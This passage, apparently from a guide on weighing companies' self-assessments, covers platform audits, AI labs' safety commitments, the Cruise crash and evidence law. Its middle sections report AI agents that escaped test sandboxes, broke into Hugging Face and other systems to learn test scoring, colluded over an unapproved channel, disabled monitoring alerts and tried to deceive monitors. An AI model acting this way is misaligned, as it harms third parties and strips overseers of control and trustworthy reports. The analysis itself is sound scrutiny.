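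The first was the consultancy FTI, whose *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) gave X a negative opinion overall but concluded that X complied with the duty to maintain an advertising archive. FTI warned that the archive's search function might be impractical for users. The European Commission (2026) later found the archive unreliable and insufficiently transparent, which made it hard for researchers to use. Its published decision has a separate heading for a claim about the audit's conclusions on the archive, but the Commission still found a breach. FTI and the Commission may have seen similar weaknesses and disagreed about whether they were serious enough to break the law.

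FTI's finding on deceptive design was closer to the Commission's: X had no established process for identifying designs that manipulate users. But FTI criticized X's controls in general, whereas the Commission objected to a specific feature, a "verified" badge that anyone could buy without a meaningful identity check.

X accepted some of FTI's advice and said in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that it had repaired a faulty contact page. But it declined to change how it enforced its rules on accounts with many followers, which FTI thought might be getting special treatment. X replied that posts from these accounts spread further and so needed to be moderated first.

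According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give a platform negative conclusions on managing systemic risks. The platform, X, declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired BDO instead for the second year.

In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X's new auditor, BDO, gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including all three that the Commission later found X had breached. BDO said it did not know enough about the reasons for the investigation to design adequate tests. It gave a negative overall opinion because of these gaps, and said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Quoting only that phrase would give a very misleading impression of X's compliance.

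BDO was following guidance from an industry group of audit firms. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later disagrees with them. Auditors who follow this guidance will often give no conclusion on the duties that readers most want an independent opinion on. If AI auditors did the same, a company's reports could omit the most important questions whenever a serious incident led to an official investigation.

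Across all platforms, KPMG (2026), which audits several of them, counted positive audit opinions rising from 72% to 79% between the first and second years and negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, but their auditors may also have become more lenient, and the most critical auditor had lost its client. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms' auditors assessed disclosure of paid influencer posts and found that every platform passed, even though the auditors interpreted the duty inconsistently.

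### A weak official check in New York

A public authority can also miss violations if it doesn't check carefully. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

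Most of those 32 companies could have truthfully said that the city had reviewed them and found nothing wrong, but the state auditors' results show that this would have been weak evidence of compliance. The auditors' results are not final either, because the auditors identified potential violations and no court has ruled on them. A buyer who hears that an authority has checked a company should ask what the authority examined and whether it made a decision.

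### Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

No one is known to have repeated a random sample of AI companies' safety tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Most critics compare a company's framework with its later conduct. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several apparent mismatches found by the Midas Project, the watchdog in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

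In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had also run additional ones. A week after the release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which Gallagher took as a sign that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. Google may have tested the updated mode properly, but outsiders could not check this while people were already using it.

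xAI's case is more straightforward. Its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. OpenAI defended itself in much the same way over Codex. In such cases, repeating the company's test would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the company promised.

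A company can also change the threshold or the test. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, examined Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro's hacking ability. Two months before releasing the model, Google reworded the relevant threshold. A model met the old version if it could cut the cost of a serious cyberattack by a factor of ten or more, and meets the new one if it would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google also introduced 13 harder challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, though it had solved 11 of the 12 old ones.

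The harder challenges made sense because a test can't measure much further progress once a model passes almost all of it. But the same model could look close to dangerous on one set and harmless on the other, so readers need both results, and an explanation of which one matters, to judge Google's conclusion.

Even careful staff may feel pressure to reach a conclusion that suits their company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could force the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. His work on the policy makes him a good source on the pressure, but a weaker one on whether it had any effect.

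These examples come from campaigners who look for broken promises, so they can't show what proportion of promises companies keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more systematic. For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. It also concluded that companies' stated commitments were an unreliable guide to their safety practices.

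The index is itself a private judgement, though one made by outsiders. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. One reviewer is the president of Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, and the institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It had to rely heavily on what companies published, and only five of the nine answered its survey.

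The grades also cover much more than legal compliance. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which no law requires. A company may therefore get an F without having broken any law, and it can't use a C+ as a defence in court.

### How much a clean report should change your mind

Suppose 1,000 companies have the same safety duty and 800 comply. Before reading any report, you would give a company an 80% chance of having complied. All the numbers in this example are invented.

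A company that complies gets a clean report 95% of the time, whether it reviews itself or hires an auditor. But of the 200 companies that don't comply, 70% get a clean report if they review themselves, compared with 20% if an independent auditor examines them.

| Report | Companies that complied | Companies that did not | Chance that a company with this report complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean self-review | 760 | 140 | 84% |
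| Adverse self-review | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Clean audit | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Adverse audit | 40 | 160 | 20% |

A clean self-review raises the chance that a company complied only from 80% to 84%, because most companies that broke the rules also have one. A clean audit raises it to 95%. These results assume that 70% of rule-breaking companies get a clean self-review and 20% get a clean audit. Those assumptions are not far from the results in Gujarat, where auditors missed 65% of breaches under the old system and 14% under the new one, although the Gujarat figures are for individual readings, not whole companies.

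An adverse self-review has a much larger effect than a clean one, cutting the chance of compliance from 80% to 40%. Companies usually want a clean result, so they may produce one whether or not they complied, but they have little reason to report a breach that did not happen. The example may understate the effect. If only 1% of compliant companies wrongly gave themselves an adverse review, the chance would fall to about 12%.

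A company's admission of a fault is usually better evidence than its own finding that it complied. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI's admission about the limits of its monitoring is more informative than its statement that it was confident it had complied, because it would have had an obvious reason to express confidence either way. However, a company that admits one fault may have others, and may even disclose a small problem in the hope that nobody will look for a larger one.

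Several clean reports may be little better than one. A second clean self-review of the same company would raise the chance of compliance from 84% to about 88% if it could catch mistakes the first had missed, but the chance would stay at 84% if both reviewers lacked the same crucial fact. PwC's three clean opinions on Facebook were probably closer to the second case, since Facebook allegedly never told PwC how it decided whom to punish.

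The value of a clean review also depends on how willing companies are to admit breaches. If companies became more secretive, and 90% of those that don't comply gave themselves a clean review, a clean review would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of compliance from 80% to only 81%, so readers might as well ignore it.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Auditors in Gujarat missed 65% of breaches, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for AI companies' self-reviews. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's legal limits were numerical, and an engineer could return a few days later with the same equipment and measure again. AI companies, by contrast, set many of their own thresholds, their tests quickly become too easy, and outsiders often can't access the model the company tested.

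These differences could make AI assessments more or less reliable. Some auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements, whereas AI companies and evaluators often do extensive technical work and sometimes publish embarrassing results. But AI assessors have to make many more judgements, so an assessment can favour the company even if none of its numbers are invented.

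The Facebook and X cases prove that a company can have a clean assessment while facing serious official allegations or findings, but they can't show how often this happens. Authorities investigated these companies because they already suspected something, and a regulator that agrees with a private auditor seldom makes the news. The Gujarat trial is better evidence of frequency because the engineers did not choose factories on suspicion.

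The causes of the errors seem likely to affect AI assessments too. PwC used company-specific criteria, and BDO stated that X was responsible for interpreting its own duties and developing benchmarks. SB 53 similarly lets developers write their own frameworks. PwC allegedly never learned of an important practice, and an AI evaluator may not see everything that happens inside a laboratory. X replaced an auditor that had criticized it, and most AI companies are still free to do the same.

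Repeating a random sample of tests might also work for AI. A public body could rerun a fifth of the evaluations in a system card, without telling the developer in advance which ones. It would need access to the same version of the model and enough computing power. The reruns could reveal invented or careless results, though they would not settle disputes like those over Codex and Grok Code Fast 1.

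## Judging a company's investigation of its own incident

Investigators can't rerun an incident the way a public body can rerun a developer's safety tests, so they have to work from logs, messages and people's memories. Because the company involved usually controls access to most of this evidence, its own investigation is often the first detailed account, and outsiders may wait months or years for another.

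### Six questions

In an earlier example, a Tarn model forged log entries and copied files from another firm's server, and Tarn took 24 days to report the episode to the state. Suppose Tarn now publishes an investigation of it. A reader could ask:

- Who commissioned it? Investigators who report to the board can criticise the chief executive more freely than those who report to the chief executive.
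- What did the company ask them to find out? "Why did the model forge the entries?" and "Why did managers wait 24 days?" call for different evidence, and a thorough answer to one may leave the other untouched.
- Which records and people did they reach? Logs can show what the model did. To learn what managers knew beforehand, investigators need emails and interviews.
- What did they leave out? Tarn might describe one episode in great detail and omit three similar ones.
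- Did they address the law? Investigators who conclude that the model behaved badly have not decided whether Tarn should have reported it within fifteen days.
- Who could contradict them? The firm whose files the model copied has its own server records, so it can check that part of the account. It can't check what Tarn's managers said to each other.

A careful reader can often tell from an investigation report who commissioned the investigation and why, but omissions are much harder to spot. They tend to emerge only when someone with separate records publishes a different account, as several parties did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

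### The first accounts of the break-in

Hugging Face published its account first. On 16 July it disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems, and wrote that this matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without help. Hugging Face was a good source on what the intruder did inside its systems, but it could not tell from its records how the attack had started inside another company.

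OpenAI explained on 21 July that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

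OpenAI's post could establish where the attack came from. There was little reason to doubt OpenAI on that, since the admission was damaging, and few others had the records to link the attack to its testing. KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made that link.

Readers who saw only the July coverage probably pictured a much smaller event than the one the California Attorney General's Office describes in its November complaint. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reported that three models were involved, and described a burst of activity lasting hours. The complaint alleges an attack of roughly two and a half days by hundreds of agents. The two accounts are compatible, because one model can run as many separate agents at once and the hours may refer to the most intense part.

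OpenAI also promised a more thorough report, which it was preparing with Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) cites the title of OpenAI's post, which describes the two companies as partners in addressing the incident. Working together made sense because each had records the other lacked, but it also meant that the outsider best able to contradict OpenAI was helping it produce the fuller account. This doesn't suggest that Hugging Face hid anything, but a partner may be less inclined than an opponent to ask why OpenAI had missed the escape, and Hugging Face had no power to demand an answer.

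The post of 21 July was one of several disclosures. A day earlier, OpenAI had revealed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company had paused that model. For a reader asking what the Hugging Face account left out, this was an early clue that the problem was wider than one test.

### What METR could establish

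In an investigation published in August, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first suggested that the models were looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

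That correction counts in METR's favour, because an investigator who only wanted to please OpenAI could have repeated the first explanation. The difference between the two explanations matters to engineers. A company that thinks its agents are stealing answers may move the answers somewhere safer. But if the agents are trying to learn how the test is graded, they may go after any system that might contain that information, and moving the answers won't help much.

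METR's independence had limits. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company had "commissioned and published a separate independent report" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), presumably METR's. METR also used an OpenAI model related to one in the attack. Investigators can hardly read the records of 1,200 agents without AI, but a related model might overlook the same things as the agents it is examining.

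The scope of METR's investigation matters more than its independence. METR called the investigation brief and said it covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its findings about the agents could all be correct without answering the legal questions, which are mostly about people: whether managers knew that the test environment was weak, whether anyone had noticed earlier escapes and decided to carry on, and whether OpenAI was telling the public something that its own engineers knew to be untrue.

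OpenAI published another post on 26 August. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company has since called the attack a "warning shot" and described agents that can work around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions without human direction. It also said it was strengthening its safeguards and moving tests into more isolated environments.

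This language is frank about the danger, but the agents are the subject of almost every sentence. At least one admission concerns the company's own conduct more directly. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. This is more useful for deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care than a long description of what the agents did, because it concerns a precaution that the company's own experts valued and the company didn't take.

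### From a letter to a lawsuit

Early in August, before METR or OpenAI had finished, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. Press coverage and officials' announcements generally put the number of states at 15, as City & State PA (2026) does, but Forkast, a trade news site, names 16: Iowa, which led the effort, and 15 others.

Officials presented the letter as a call for transparency, but Forkast interpreted it mainly as a way to preserve evidence for a possible lawsuit. The states warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of possible sanctions for failing to keep relevant documents, including material on unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures. The letter could not establish anything about the break-in, but it made deleting awkward messages much riskier for anyone at OpenAI. Without such messages, a court may never learn what managers knew.

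Readers should check officials' descriptions as carefully as a company's. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. According to every detailed account, the model escaped while it was still being tested. The difference could matter in court because a company that sells a dangerous product may have broken different laws from one that fails to contain an experiment.

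Alabama then issued the subpoena described earlier, under a section of its deceptive trade practices law. California already had an investigation open when it served its own subpoena at the end of September. Investigators could learn much more from a subpoena than from a letter if OpenAI complied fully, because a subpoena can require internal records that no company would volunteer. California says OpenAI did not comply fully.

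In its complaint, filed on 16 November, California dismisses part of OpenAI's response as "self-serving blog posts" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI also provided a few dozen redacted messages, which the state describes as external communications, so OpenAI had apparently already sent them to people outside the company. The state says they contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

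If that is accurate, California sued without having seen OpenAI's internal emails about the tests, which affects how much weight the complaint deserves. The state alleges, for example, that the break-in was the predictable result of a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It may be able to prove this later, but it seems to have had few internal documents to support the claim when it filed. The L.A. Times reports that the Attorney General's Office is still asking anyone with relevant information to get in touch.

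Much of the complaint relies on what OpenAI disclosed. According to the Associated Press, California cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring, and a paper OpenAI published a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. The state's figure of about 700 agents, reported by IBTimes UK, matches METR's. When an official document and a company's report agree like this, a reader can't assume that two investigators reached the same result independently.

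### More than 80 incidents

The same caution applies to the best-known number in the case, the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges. The figure came from OpenAI, and according to KPBS, the state says it is higher than any the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

This is the clearest example of what the public process added. OpenAI had already published several accounts, but they described far fewer incidents. It told the state the larger number only after an investigation had begun. It is still hard to judge from the number how serious the incidents were. IBTimes UK points out that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some cases may have involved agents that briefly reached a website they shouldn't have.

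Attorney General Rob Bonta was less careful when he called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A casual reader could easily take this to mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but the complaint alleges 80 losses of control, a much broader category.

The state describes some of the more serious incidents. It alleges that agents gained access to databases of code used by many applications, informational websites, and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It also alleges that a swarm of agents compromised OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access. According to IBTimes UK, one episode involved non-public data from Australian government websites in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

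That date could matter because California claims that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about a danger and went ahead, whereas missing them may mean that its monitoring was poor. An investigation confined to the agents can't show which happened, and California can't tell until it obtains more internal records or questions the staff under oath.

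OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state's complaint cites this as evidence of poor monitoring. This account would help OpenAI rebut any suggestion that it knowingly let the attack continue, but the company still has to explain why a victim noticed its agents first.

### Why the state pleaded unfair competition and public nuisance

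California has not explained why it chose the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance over SB 53, which might seem the obvious law for such a case. But SB 53 would have been awkward to use.

KQED concluded that the act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason seems right on the known facts, but the second is less certain. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, which a model can have without deceiving its developer.

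California could therefore argue that any deception during the test was reportable. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But it would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one software company falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A suit over the missing report would have begun with a difficult dispute over definitions, and the state could have lost before a court looked at how OpenAI ran its tests.

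Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name a person who relied on it. The state argues that OpenAI's assurances about strict control and constant oversight were misleading, partly because the company was removing safeguards from the models it tested.

OpenAI can fairly say that it had to switch off the filters for the test, because a company can't learn how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Switching them off is therefore not evidence of carelessness by itself. The state has a stronger case about the safeguards that remained. If OpenAI told the public that its test environments were secure and closely watched, it had to make sure that they were, especially for models whose ordinary protections it had removed.

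This claim depends mainly on what OpenAI said before July and what its staff knew at the time. None of the accounts from that summer focused on either. Even a complete and accurate report on the agents could provide almost no evidence for or against the claim.

A public nuisance claim also suits the state because a court can order whoever is responsible for the nuisance to end it, and the state is at least as worried about the next escape as the last one. California law uses the term for harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

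This looks like the harder claim to win. The known victims are particular organisations, and most internet users have not noticed any effect. A court would have to accept that a small risk to each of millions of people already counts as a nuisance. But the claim becomes more plausible if the state can show that escapes were frequent and that OpenAI could not reliably detect them, which helps explain why the state emphasises the figure of 80.

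### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its spokesperson listed published reports, stronger safeguards, notices to affected organisations, and a new framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. The spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

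The list is relevant to what a court should order, since a judge who finds that OpenAI has already fixed its test environments may see less need for an injunction. But the list is weak evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled people before the attack, because a company can break a promise in June and still publish an honest report about it in August.

OpenAI has some reason to feel singled out. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to Johnson, METR testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the whole industry tests models this way, a suit against one company may seem arbitrary.

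But the same evidence may help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and had then gone further than the researcher asked. KQED also quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who worked there on what would happen once models could hack through the infrastructure around them. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected the attack if people in the industry widely understood the danger.

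OpenAI and the state also disagree about whether the company has cooperated. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and will continue to. The state accuses it of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Outsiders can't tell who is right because they haven't seen the subpoena responses. A judge can review the responses and order OpenAI to produce more. Such an order would be better evidence of whether OpenAI has cooperated than either side's account.

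### Anthropic's judgement of its own models

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. The models had evidence that the systems around them were real, but gave it too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that the models had tried to conceal their actions.

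This is a fairly severe verdict for a company to reach about its own product. The company could have blamed everything on the configuration error, since the models had been told something false, and many readers would have accepted that. Like other admissions against a company's interest, the verdict is easier to believe than a clean result would have been.

When Anthropic called Claude "reckless", it was using the word in its ordinary sense to describe software, not in the legal sense that a court might apply to a company. A lawyer for one of the victims would want to know who set up the tests, whether anyone checked the connection, how soon Anthropic noticed and whether the same mistake had happened before. Anthropic might have been careless even if Claude had behaved perfectly until it reached a real system, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution with a model that behaved terribly.

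Anthropic's alignment researchers were making a technical judgement when they found that the models hid nothing, but that judgement can have legal consequences. SB 53's reporting duty depends partly on whether a model deceived its developer. That part of the duty would not apply to these incidents if Anthropic is right, but it might if a regulator found deception in the same transcripts. The researchers are well qualified to interpret a transcript, but they also work for the company that would have had to file the report.

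The assessment was also limited to four cases, which did not include a separate one that British government testers had reported. Saying that Anthropic found no concealment "in its incidents" would therefore overstate the assessment's findings. The missing case is the one in which someone outside the company had first-hand knowledge of what happened.

### Cruise's robotaxi crash

California's suit against OpenAI may take years. The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is already over, so the company's investigation can be compared with what several authorities later decided.

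On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials the next day. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, but nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it first heard about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video.

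On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers because, it said, the cars were not safe for public roads and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The investigation compares well with most that companies commission. The firm reported to the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and examined both the crash and how managers had dealt with officials. It reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, separately examined the car's behaviour and found that the car tried to pull over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

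The firm criticised Cruise for poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. But the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead anyone. It said they had meant to rely on the video to show officials what had happened, and that a bad internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly.

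The authorities continued after the report came out.

| Authority | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and at least two years of closer oversight |
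| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement, with a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of obligations |

Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps certain promises.

### What the public process added

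Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. The federal offence requires an intention to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and ten months earlier Quinn Emanuel had not found enough evidence of an intention to mislead. Prosecutors may have had evidence the firm lacked, or may have interpreted the same evidence less generously. A company can also be criminally responsible for what one employee does, so the charge did not require its leaders to have shared a plan to deceive. And Cruise may have preferred an admission and a modest fine to the risk of a trial, in which case the admission is weaker evidence than it appears. Without a trial, outsiders cannot be sure which explanation is right.

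NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty is easier to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's report. A federal order required Cruise to report certain crashes within set deadlines, and an incomplete crash report could violate that order whatever its author intended. Even if Quinn Emanuel was entirely right that no one meant to mislead the regulator, that would not show that Cruise had complied with the order.

The public authorities also did things that a law firm cannot. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash, long before the private investigation finished. NHTSA and the Justice Department imposed multi-year obligations that Cruise could not drop by publishing a new policy. Because several agencies were asking about the same crash, they could compare what Cruise had told each of them. That seems to be how the DMV learned about the dragging.

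The private report had the advantage of appearing ten months before the last of the public outcomes, and it gave ordinary readers far more detail about who knew what. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of Cruise's size, and none followed a contested trial. The suspension of its permits probably hurt Cruise much more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

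OpenAI is in a better position than Cruise in one respect. Cruise had a clear duty to report the crash, so NHTSA could penalize it for what it left out. If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, an incomplete account may not have broken any reporting rule. California has to prove instead that OpenAI deceived the public or created a nuisance, and to do that it will need internal records that the state says OpenAI has not handed over.

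## Using a company's findings in an investigation or at trial

An investigator can follow up almost any lead, including a blog post or an anonymous tip, but a trial court is more selective about what it admits as evidence. Under American evidence law, a judge may let a jury read a company's incident report when the company's opponent offers it, but exclude the same report when the company offers it in its own defence.

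Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. States have their own rules, and the California Evidence Code will govern the state's suit against OpenAI because the case is in San Francisco Superior Court.

### A company's words used against it

The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces the federal definition of hearsay: a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't question the person who made the statement.

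This objection makes little sense when the statement is the opponent's own, because a company has no need to cross-examine itself and can call a witness to explain what it meant. *Rule 801* therefore lets a party use its opponent's statements, including those of anyone the opponent authorised to speak on the subject. It also covers statements that employees made about matters within their jobs while they were employed, and other people's statements that the opponent adopted as true.

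California has similar rules for authorised and adopted statements but no general rule admitting statements by ordinary employees. Suppose a junior engineer at the fictional developer Tarn writes to a colleague that the company's test environment is "full of holes". If test environments are part of the engineer's job, a claimant can use the message in federal court to prove that the holes existed. In a California court, the claimant would have to show that the engineer had authority to speak for Tarn, or find another exception. The message could still help to prove that Tarn had received a warning, because a statement is hearsay only if it is offered to prove that it is true.

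OpenAI's blog posts about the Hugging Face break-in are clearly its own statements. It is less clear whether the evaluator METR's report on the attack also counts as OpenAI's statement. California could argue that OpenAI adopted METR's findings by commissioning and publishing the report, and OpenAI could answer that publishing an outsider's opinion doesn't mean agreeing with it. That answer would weaken each time OpenAI cited the report as accurate.

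### The lawsuit built on companies' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to stop each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Like the state, they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

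The complaint bases much of its case on the companies' own warnings. It cites OpenAI's description of the break-in as a "warning shot". It also cites a filing two days earlier in which Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs can probably use Anthropic's filing against Anthropic. To prove the same risk against Meta, they would need Meta's own statements, an expert or an exception to the hearsay rule. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in a 2023 interview that AI could destroy civilization, but to use that against SpaceX, the plaintiffs would have to show that he was speaking for the company. They also cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who compared the danger to something much larger than a nuclear meltdown, according to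 Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. If Robinson gave that warning after leaving OpenAI, it isn't OpenAI's statement under the federal rule, and the plaintiffs may need to call him as a witness.

Even admissible warnings may not prove much, because a forecast that AI could cause a disaster doesn't identify a precaution that a particular company failed to take. The warnings are better evidence of what the companies knew. The complaint quoted in Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* alleges that they "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

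Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, as claiming that companies may not release products they know are unsafe "in any respect". That goes too far, because the law lets carmakers sell cars even though they know people will die in them.

As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must also have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a requirement that doesn't apply to the Attorney General. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and a court will have to decide whether that is enough.

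If the suit succeeds, executives may become more reluctant to discuss AI's dangers publicly. They couldn't go completely silent, because a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks.

### The same report offered by the company

A company can't use the rule on opponents' statements to introduce its own statements, according to an Indiana University teaching text on evidence. If Tarn wants to use its own report to prove to a jury that its safeguards were sound, it needs a separate exception to the hearsay rule, most obviously the one for business records.

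On 25 December 1940, a train hit a car at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts, badly injuring the driver and killing his wife. The driver sued, alleging that the crew had failed to ring the bell, blow the whistle or light the headlight. Two days after the crash, a railroad manager interviewed the train's engineer with an official from the state's utilities commission present. The engineer died before the trial, so the railroad offered the signed interview as evidence, arguing that it took such statements in the regular course of business.

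In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been right to exclude an accident statement offered by a railroad. A railroad needs payrolls and bills of lading to run its business, but the main use of an accident statement was "in litigating, not in railroading". If such statements were admitted, the court reasoned, any company could routinely record its own version of accidents and show the records to juries without exposing anyone to cross-examination.

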